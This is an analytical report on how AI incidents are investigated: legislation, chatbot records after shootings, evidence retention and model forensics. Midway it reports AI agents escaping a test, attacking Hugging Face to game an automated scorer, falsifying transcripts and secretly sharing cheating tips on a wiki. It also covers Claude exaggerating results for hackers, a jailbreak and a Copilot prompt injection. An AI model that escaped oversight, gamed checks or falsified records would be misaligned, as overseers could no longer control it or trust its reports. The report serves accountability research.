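As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 counts them only if someone is. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor could demand unredacted records and would have to disclose any significant limits on what it could examine. Officials could see the full report and the material behind it.

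This would be a real improvement on a report that nobody has to check. But the assessor's main task would be to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which it could do without working out what the model had contributed to a particular death. The assessor might also have approved those safeguards before the incident. Under the bill, an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified is found to have had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. An assessor that missed a problem before the incident would therefore have good reason to overlook it afterwards.

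The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would grant the most explicit investigative powers of the three. The Secretary of Commerce could subpoena documents and testimony, and could investigate outside the United States where the law allows. The bill also covers near misses, including serious incidents avoided only through luck or a user's incompetence. Developers would have seven days to report, or less if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

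However, the Secretary could use subpoenas only to check whether a developer had complied with the bill, mainly by reporting properly. The scope of this power is open to argument. A report must include any cause that the developer knows of or suspects, so an official could reasonably claim to need the logs to see whether the developer had left something out. The developer's lawyers would answer that the bill requires their client to report only what it already knows, and doesn't entitle the government to investigate further.

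The bill would also bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. No government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the information to deal with a danger to the public, and prosecutors could still rely on evidence they had obtained independently. These limits are closer to the protection that witnesses get from a safety board than to ordinary regulation. They should make reports franker, but police and victims would have to find the same facts again themselves.

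*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act's powers only in general terms, mentioning incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority. The draft's most useful feature for an investigator may be the placement of government evaluators inside AI companies, which Hashim and colleagues describe. An evaluator already on site could ask for the logs on the day of an incident, before they are routinely deleted or the company becomes reluctant to share them. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

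### A chatbot company's records after two shootings

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The attacker also died. Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence, and the company had banned the account. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the Canadian police after the shooting, and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

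The police first learned of the conversations from OpenAI. Canadian police can ask a judge to order a company to produce records, but they can't ask for records they don't know about. If a US company refuses, the formal route is a request to the US government under a treaty, which can take months. A duty to report might have helped, but the US laws and bills on frontier models are aimed at bigger disasters or at models that escape control. Eight deaths would not reach SB 53's threshold for most kinds of misuse, and nobody had been hurt when OpenAI banned the account.

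Public discussion of the case has often confused what OpenAI knew with what ChatGPT contributed to the attack. The employees' messages from June 2025 would help establish what OpenAI knew. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, and the courts could order it to disclose those messages. To establish what ChatGPT contributed, an investigator would need the attacker's conversations with it, including those on the second account, and evidence about everything else that influenced the attacker.

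It is also uncertain whether a warning would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns and later returned them. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and said it would now refer such an account to the police. That may be the right policy, but the change doesn't show that people died because of the old one.

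A coroner's inquest would suit these questions better than a trial. In British Columbia, an inquest can summon witnesses and make recommendations but may not find anyone legally responsible, so it combines powers of compulsion with some of the advantages of a safety board.

Authorities in Florida have used compulsion against OpenAI itself. In April 2025 a gunman killed two men at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors' files on the student charged with the murders included more than 200 messages exchanged with ChatGPT, some about guns and about when the student union was busy. A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and subpoenaed its policies and training materials on users who threaten violence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and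 had not encouraged the attack.

That reply is an argument about causation. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine in a few minutes, the shooting would probably have happened without ChatGPT. The messages record exactly what the chatbot wrote, which is more than the investigators in the invented water-plant case ever had, but they can't establish what the gunman would have done without it. Uthmeier's subpoena might reveal whether OpenAI had ignored warnings about this kind of use. That would be evidence of negligence, but it wouldn't prove that ChatGPT changed the outcome.

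The two Florida investigations also needed different facts. To convict a gunman, prosecutors must prove that he fired the gun and meant to kill. They may use his conversations as evidence of planning, but they don't need to establish whether the chatbot's answers helped him. That question becomes important only when somebody accuses the company. Investigators in a legal case can therefore obtain every relevant record without examining the AI's causal role.

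Many cases also end before a court examines the evidence. Most American criminal cases finish with a guilty plea, and companies often settle civil ones. In April 2024, just as the trial was about to begin, Tesla reached a confidential settlement with the family of a driver killed in Mountain View. The NTSB had published its findings on the crash four years earlier. A settlement may well be the best result for the family, but it leaves the public without a judgment on what the software did.

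### Silence, expertise and the military

Powers of compulsion are better at obtaining documents than testimony. In the United States, witnesses can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Companies have no such right, so an AI company would have to hand over an engineer's emails, but the engineer could decline to explain them. The threat of punishment can also leave later investigators with less evidence, because employees who expect a prosecution may stop writing down their doubts.

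Someone who lives abroad can decline to attend an interview. The French prosecutors who searched X's Paris office invited its owner, Elon Musk, to an interview in Paris in April 2026, and he did not appear. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to help with the investigation. French police could search the Paris office, but they have no such power over Grok's developers or servers in the United States.

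Investigators may also have a legal right to evidence that they can't read. After the Key Largo crash, according to evidence in the lawsuit, a police investigator took parts of the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The family's own expert recovered it years later. Chatbot conversations are easier to understand than a car's memory chip, but an officer who wants to know why a model gave a dangerous answer would face the same difficulty, and might also turn to the developer for help. California's Office of Emergency Services has more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with language models. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would be one solution. Courts and regulators could also appoint their own experts, as the AI Office can, but they would have to compete with AI companies for the same few people.

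The largest gap is military use. The AI Act exempts it, and the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, exempts lawful federal activity. To investigate the Minab strike under such a law, an American regulator would first have to establish that the strike was unlawful, which is one of the questions the regulator would be trying to answer.

The Minab victims' families would probably also fail if they sued the US government or a software company in American courts. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had worked on Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that US law bars claims that arise from combat by the armed forces and applied the same principle to the companies, so there was no trial on whether Aegis was defective.

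The armed forces can compel evidence from their own members. In the *Vincennes* case, Navy investigators recovered the data that Aegis had recorded and found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship. Within weeks, the investigators had used logs and sworn testimony to establish the system's causal role almost completely. But the Navy was investigating itself, and it decided how much of the report to release.

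## Developers and the outside assessors they admit

The Navy could work out within weeks what Aegis had done because it held the data and employed people who could read it. AI developers are in a similar position. A developer has its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and usually has logs of how customers have used it. Its engineers can rerun the version involved in an incident with the same instructions, and search other accounts for signs of the same user or method. Even with a court order, an outside investigator might need months to get some of these records.

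The developer may also be the first to learn of misuse, since someone planning a crime may tell only the chatbot. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the police heard of it. And a developer can close an account or warn a victim on suspicion, without the proof a prosecutor needs.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the inquiry that followed. The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over ten days, Anthropic's investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and alerted victims and authorities. They counted roughly 30 targets,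 including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. They attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002.

Anthropic had unusually good evidence of the AI's causal role. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human attention. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent, partly because several requests arrived each second, faster than a person could type them. It also reported, against its apparent commercial interest, that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the hackers and sometimes invented them.

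The percentage may overstate Claude's share of the whole campaign, because Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. The total would leave out anything they did by hand or with another company's model.

The 13-page report contains no logs, no victims' names and no "indicators of compromise", such as the network addresses and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an intruder. It also does not explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. Security researchers objected within days. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators, and Dan Tentler doubted that hackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else could. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models itself, said that people who wanted to regulate such models out of existence were scaring politicians with dubious studies.

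Outsiders still could not check who was responsible, although Anthropic had privately shared information with the affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, which may have been enough to protect the victims. A list of files might not have helped other defenders much, because the hackers relied mostly on ordinary security-testing tools. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the request rate in its public summary from thousands per second to a few per second, a correction that only someone with the logs could have made.

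Anthropic's account of what Claude did in the GTG-1002 case is probably right in outline, since the company was reading its own records and had some reason to be embarrassed by them. But readers have to take its attribution to China on trust, whereas readers of the OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita could follow the attribution and judge which steps were weak.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The developer doesn't always see the problem first. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself but, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), did not know which model the agent had used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, and one was a research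 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was closer to a malfunction than to misuse, but the organisation responsible again held most of the evidence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is fairly frank about the warnings the company missed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though they should not have been able to do either. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and their repairs wiped the message board the agents had set up. The agents built another and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its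 own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved.

The disclosure quickly prompted legislation. By 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. For investigators, a more important provision would require developers to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article by Lieu's office on his website. These records would include the model's weights and telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

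Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, together with a separate study by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the study. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, up from the two first planned. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact any non-public information. The researchers reported that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

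The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI repeatedly gave them more. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This check is useful to anyone who depends on a suspect for records, but it works only if the suspect hands over two sets of records that could contradict each other.

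The outside assessors also corrected the company's early account. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. About 700 of them had joined the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

Some of the evidence was doubtful for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's cooperation. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained enough access that they could have altered it. The researchers found no sign of serious tampering but couldn't rule it out. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making mistakes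 and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

The inquiry's scope was a bigger limitation, because it left out the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could therefore describe what the agents did, but not judge whether OpenAI had been negligent. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including the root causes, could take weeks or months. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who thought a genuinely independent investigation was impossible on OpenAI's terms. One of them, Peter Wildeford, compared the investigation to a plane-crash inquiry that begins after somebody has destroyed the wreckage.

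Nolan mainly describes another incident, which OpenAI had not made public. Nightingale, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, all in public. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, and did not say when it had first known. The European Commission had received a report on it from OpenAI but would not say when. On 28 July, OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. That may have been true, since anyone can edit a wiki, but it gave readers no hint of the wiki incident. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) later asked OpenAI why it had not disclosed such incidents and whether it had denied METR and Redwood any data they requested.

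### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors who arrive after an incident have to negotiate their terms in a hurry. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing assessors inside the company before an incident. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose early in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

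Anthropic and OpenAI both announced schemes of this kind in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a team from METR "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't veto what the team publishes.

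OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
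| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but not about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Company's control over the text | Can require redactions | Sees the report first; can request redactions and a delay |
| Main purpose | Assessing risk | Checking OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour |

The right to publish is less useful when the evidence has to stay secret. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers still have to trust METR about what that material shows.

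A more awkward restriction in Transluce's terms bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, so it could have told the public nothing about the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone besides the company's managers will read them. Transluce can ask for more access during its work and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

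Assessors also have less access to staff than employees do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying training, tests and internal use. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction on contact might not matter much when assessors are testing a model, but after an incident it could stop an employee from quietly telling them that a manager had ignored a warning.

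Neither scheme seems designed for investigating incidents, least of all misuse by customers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests, while Apollo Research will look for models that try to undermine human control. If a customer used ChatGPT to plan a poisoning, neither organization would have any reason to read his conversations.

### When the customer is the military

A developer may see almost nothing of how its model is used on a classified military network. In a court statement in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, said that the company could not read what military users typed into Claude or switch the model off, and could update it only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. So Anthropic could not have checked its own logs to find out whether Claude played a part at Minab. It would have had to ask the Pentagon or Palantir, which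 makes Maven.

A developer may take a risk just by asking how its model was used. News outlets reported that US forces had used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. US officials then told journalists that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid, and they treated the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

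Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any such restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Klare reports that the military barred Anthropic from providing services and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over its role.

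The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority's view is in some tension with Ramasamy's statement, but a company that can't change a model in use may still influence the next version, because it trains that version too.

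The dispute was about conditions on future use, so it doesn't settle whether a supplier may ask questions after a strike has killed civilians. It would still make most suppliers hesitate to ask. Some features that would help an investigator, such as remote logging or the power to freeze a model version, might also look like the kind of influence that worried the court.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that its agreement with the Pentagon let it run its own safety checks and kept OpenAI employees with security clearances involved. Those employees might see something useful after an incident, but they probably couldn't lawfully tell the public or even most of their colleagues.

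### Conflicts of interest and models without logs

A developer's willingness to report an incident depends partly on who looks bad. When outsiders misuse a model, the blame falls on them, and the report may even advertise how capable the model is. Developers publish a good deal about such cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 labels for hostile actors under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Developers are less forthcoming about their own failures. OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced the break-in, and confirmed the wiki incident only after journalists had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not address the claim about executives.

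Outside assessors reduce this problem but introduce another. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR have to stay in a company's good graces to keep their access. METR's researchers worried that a harsh report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage developers from inviting outside assessors again, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the concern, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without it. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure because Boeing can't exclude it from a crash investigation.

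Even an honest developer can do little when the incident involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no logs because the conversations never reach its computers, and it can't ban a user or recall the copies. Any records are on the user's machine or with a company that hosts the model. When Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts, it also lost its ability to see what the hackers were doing, and they could have continued with an open-weight model without any developer noticing.

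Open weights make it easier to examine the model itself. An investigator can keep a copy and test it years later without anyone's permission, whereas METR could not run OpenAI's prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Hugging Face's security team used open models to reconstruct the attack on its systems, so it didn't need a suspect's model for the analysis. But if a suspect has trained an open model further, the public copy may behave differently from the version he used, and the only copy of that version may be on his laptop.

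## What evidence an AI system leaves and how long it lasts

A suspect can wipe a laptop in an evening, and AI companies routinely delete many of their customers' conversations within weeks. Legal powers and technical skill are of little use to an investigator who starts after the evidence has been deleted. The five kinds of investigator tend to start at very different times, so they would find different evidence even if they all had the same right to see it.

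### Three levels of access

In their August 2026 paper, Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify AI investigations by what the investigator can access. With white-box access, an investigator has the model's weights and the record of how its developer made it, including the training data. With grey-box access, the investigator has evidence of how someone used the model, including the logs, system prompt, settings, documents the system could look up and actions it took, but not the model itself. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

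A developer examining its own model usually has white-box access, a business that deploys someone else's model has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives afterwards has black-box access. But the levels depend on what evidence is available rather than which institution is investigating, and an investigator with one kind of evidence may lack another. Anthropic, for example, has Claude's weights but not the Pentagon's logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that real access is often patchy and use the three levels as shorthand.

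### From chip memory to training data

Computer-forensics specialists have long collected evidence in "order of volatility", starting with the evidence that will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer, they collect from the processor and memory first and from disks and archives last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can usually get it |
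|---|---|---|
| Memory of the specialised chips that run the model | Until the next calculation overwrites it | Almost nobody, unless someone set up recording beforehand |
| Context window: everything the model received for one answer, including the system prompt and any documents | One request, unless the operator logs it | Whoever runs the system |
| Network traffic and commands to tools, in transit | Moments, unless someone is capturing it | Whoever runs the network |
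| Working memory of the host computer | Until the program overwrites it or stops | Whoever runs the computer, with difficulty |
| Logs of requests and answers | As long as company policy or the law requires, if logging was on | The provider, the deploying business or both |
| Documents the system can look up | Until someone edits or removes them | Usually the deploying business |
| An agent's saved actions and memory | Varies with the software | Usually the deploying business |
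| Model weights | Years, if the developer keeps them | The developer |
| Training data and records of training | Years | Usually only the developer |

Investigators should first collect the shortest-lived evidence they can reach, even if something more durable would prove more. An outsider who arrives the next day is already too late for the shortest-lived kinds and starts with the logs. The weights can't replace missing logs, because answering a question doesn't change them, so they hold no record of what the model told a particular customer.

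The table also shows that the evidence which best explains a model's behaviour is, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's words, "often the evidence least reachable to the party first affected by it". For example, a client who has lost money sees only the advice, while the training data that might explain it belongs to a company the client may never have heard of.

This is most true when the question is why a model went wrong. In a case of deliberate misuse, the best evidence is usually the conversation, and victims are in a worse position because they have no access to it and it may be gone within weeks. Police who seize the suspect's phone may still find a copy there, if he hasn't deleted it.

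### An assistant that recommends a fraud

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which can look up documents, read customers' histories and carry out transactions that pass certain checks. Over several weeks, the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes a transaction that nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), corrupted a document in the firm's files, or hidden instructions in text that the agent read. The cause might also be a model update or a weak check on transactions.

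The firm has grey-box access. It collects the prompts, logs, customer histories and records of the agent's actions, and freezes a copy of its documents. Its tests show that the suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and its logs show that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings make some explanations less likely, but the firm can't look inside the model to test the others, so its confidence is medium.

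The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data. Using training-data attribution (techniques for estimating which training examples most influenced an answer), it traces the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence.

The regulator starts with the harmful advice and whatever the firm hands over. It can save transcripts and the version name the provider reports, but then it learns that the provider has updated the model. It instead uses a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate the original, and shows that the bad advice was systematic. A surrogate would imitate the advice equally well whether the cause was poisoned training or a corrupted document, so the regulator can't tell which it was and has low confidence in any cause.

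These grades reflect how much each party could see, not how far anyone else should believe it. Only the provider can check its own finding, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that training-data attribution is often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The finding is believable here partly because the provider blamed its own model. If it had blamed the firm's documents instead, using the same access and technique, a court would have wanted someone else to repeat the work.

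The firm's finding also doesn't explain why an unauthorised transaction went through if the transaction checks ran as configured. The firm may have configured them badly, which would be its own fault regardless of who poisoned the data.

The grades are illustrative because the case is invented. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations. It is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence so far that investigators who follow it get more cases right.

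A real case supports their view of black-box evidence. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions hidden in the email, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish those instructions from the user's or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, which the public advisories left out.

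### Why running the model again may not settle it

An investigator who obtains the right model can repeat the original request but may get a different answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then usually chooses among the more likely ones partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the temperature and seed, along with the exact version of the model and system.

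Even those details may not be enough to reproduce an answer. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open-weight model the same request 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, which should have removed chance, and got 80 different answers. The software processed requests in batches whose size depended on how busy the server was, and this slightly changed the rounding in the arithmetic. A rounding difference can change one word, and then everything after it. When the team rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but an investigator can't count on it after an incident on a busy commercial service.

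After an incident, someone may also edit the documents the model looked up, or a website it visited may disappear. Some providers route requests between several models without telling the customer which one answered.

The usual remedy is to repeat the request many times, but people tend to underestimate how many attempts are needed. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is only 18 per cent for 20 attempts and reaches 95 per cent at 299. An investigator who tries 20 times and sees nothing therefore has only weak evidence that the model doesn't give the answer. If users sent the same request 10,000 times, they would get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

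A rerun that produces the dangerous answer shows that the model could have given it to the suspect, but investigators need a record of the conversation to show that it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that this uncertainty lets people plausibly deny an attack by attributing the model's behaviour to chance.

### Proving which model it was

All these tests require the investigator to have the model that was running at the time. In the invented case, the regulator had a version name, but that proves little if the provider can change the model without changing the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. They don't specify a design, and the AI Act doesn't define one either.

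A provider's server could issue a signed receipt for every answer, containing the time and hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the settings and any documents the model had looked up. An investigator could later check whether the model the provider handed over matched the receipt. Receipts would provide more evidence than depositing fingerprints of models with an inspectorate, which would show that a version existed but not that it gave a particular answer.

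With receipts, the regulator would have known that it was about to test the wrong model. Testing the right one would still require the provider to keep old weights. Receipts would not recover a deleted conversation or make answers repeatable. A dishonest provider could also sign a false receipt, so an independent party or tamper-resistant hardware would have to confirm what was actually running.

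### Custody of records that keep changing

Hashing works well for weights, because the file stays the same unless someone replaces or alters it. But employees may make daily edits to the documents that an AI system looks up, so the hashes can change without any tampering. The investigator has to take a snapshot of the documents, hash it, and record when and how they took it. Investigators can then detect later changes to the snapshot, but it may show the documents as they were weeks after the incident. Only a firm that was already saving old versions can show what the system read on the day of the incident.

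Because logs grow constantly, engineers can include in each new entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator with full control could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs in which unauthorised changes are detectable, and time-stamped records of changes to a system's model, safeguards and permitted tools.

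None of this can reveal an event the operator never logged. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list keeping custody of records that change as one of the field's unsolved problems, and warn that a culprit may configure the logging to leave out useful traces.

### How far back the logs go

A company that deletes logs on a schedule counts the retention period from the date of the conversation, not the date of the harm. If the company keeps logs for *R* days, and an investigator gets it to stop deleting them *D* days after the harm, the surviving logs go back *R − D* days before the harm. If *D* is larger than *R*, every conversation from before the harm will have been deleted.

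Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The table shows how long before the harm the logs would start under each policy.

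| Logs kept for | Investigator arrives after 10 days | After 5 months | After 1 year | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time at all | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 days | 20 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 months | About 170 days | About 30 days | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 years | About 720 days | About 580 days | 1 year | Nothing |

Suppose the man who poisoned the water supply had consulted his chatbot for 60 days before the attack. If the provider kept logs for 30 days, investigators who arrived ten days after the attack would get only the last 20 days of conversation. They would miss the beginning, which could show whether the chatbot had given him the idea. If the provider kept logs for six months, they would get the whole conversation.

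Developers and safety boards often start investigating within days, so they have the best chance of finding logs. Police may start just as quickly but not know that a chatbot was used. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police did not learn of the conversations that OpenAI flagged until eight months after they took place. Logs kept for 30 days or even six months would have been deleted by then, but a two-year retention rule for flagged accounts would have preserved them. Florida's attorney general opened his investigation of OpenAI a year after the shooting in Tallahassee, when logs kept for six months would also have been deleted.

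The OPCW's investigators at Kafr Zeita started more than seven years after the attack, which is longer than any retention period in the table. The cylinder still carried traces of chlorine that could be sampled, which would not be true of a deleted log. An AI inspectorate that started that late would need someone else to have saved the evidence first.

Retention periods vary more than the table shows. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT user's conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' conversations for five years if they allowed it to train on them. Under both policies, a careful suspect can reduce how long the record lasts by deleting conversations or changing a setting.

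Investigators can also delay the deletion of records. US law lets police ask an online service to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a court order. Such a request takes very little effort, so it makes sense to send one before anybody knows whether AI played a part.

### Duties to keep records

*Article 12* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the article doesn't list what they must contain. Systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Those records would be very useful to someone investigating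 a wrongful arrest. The article has no such list for an AI system that helps to run a waterworks, so that system's logs might comply without recording every instruction it received.

The second step is to keep the logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives the six-month minimum for providers, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a customer runs the system on its own computers, the provider may have no logs to keep. Article 26 fills much of this gap by setting the same minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains. However, data-protection law can require providers to delete logs before six months have passed.

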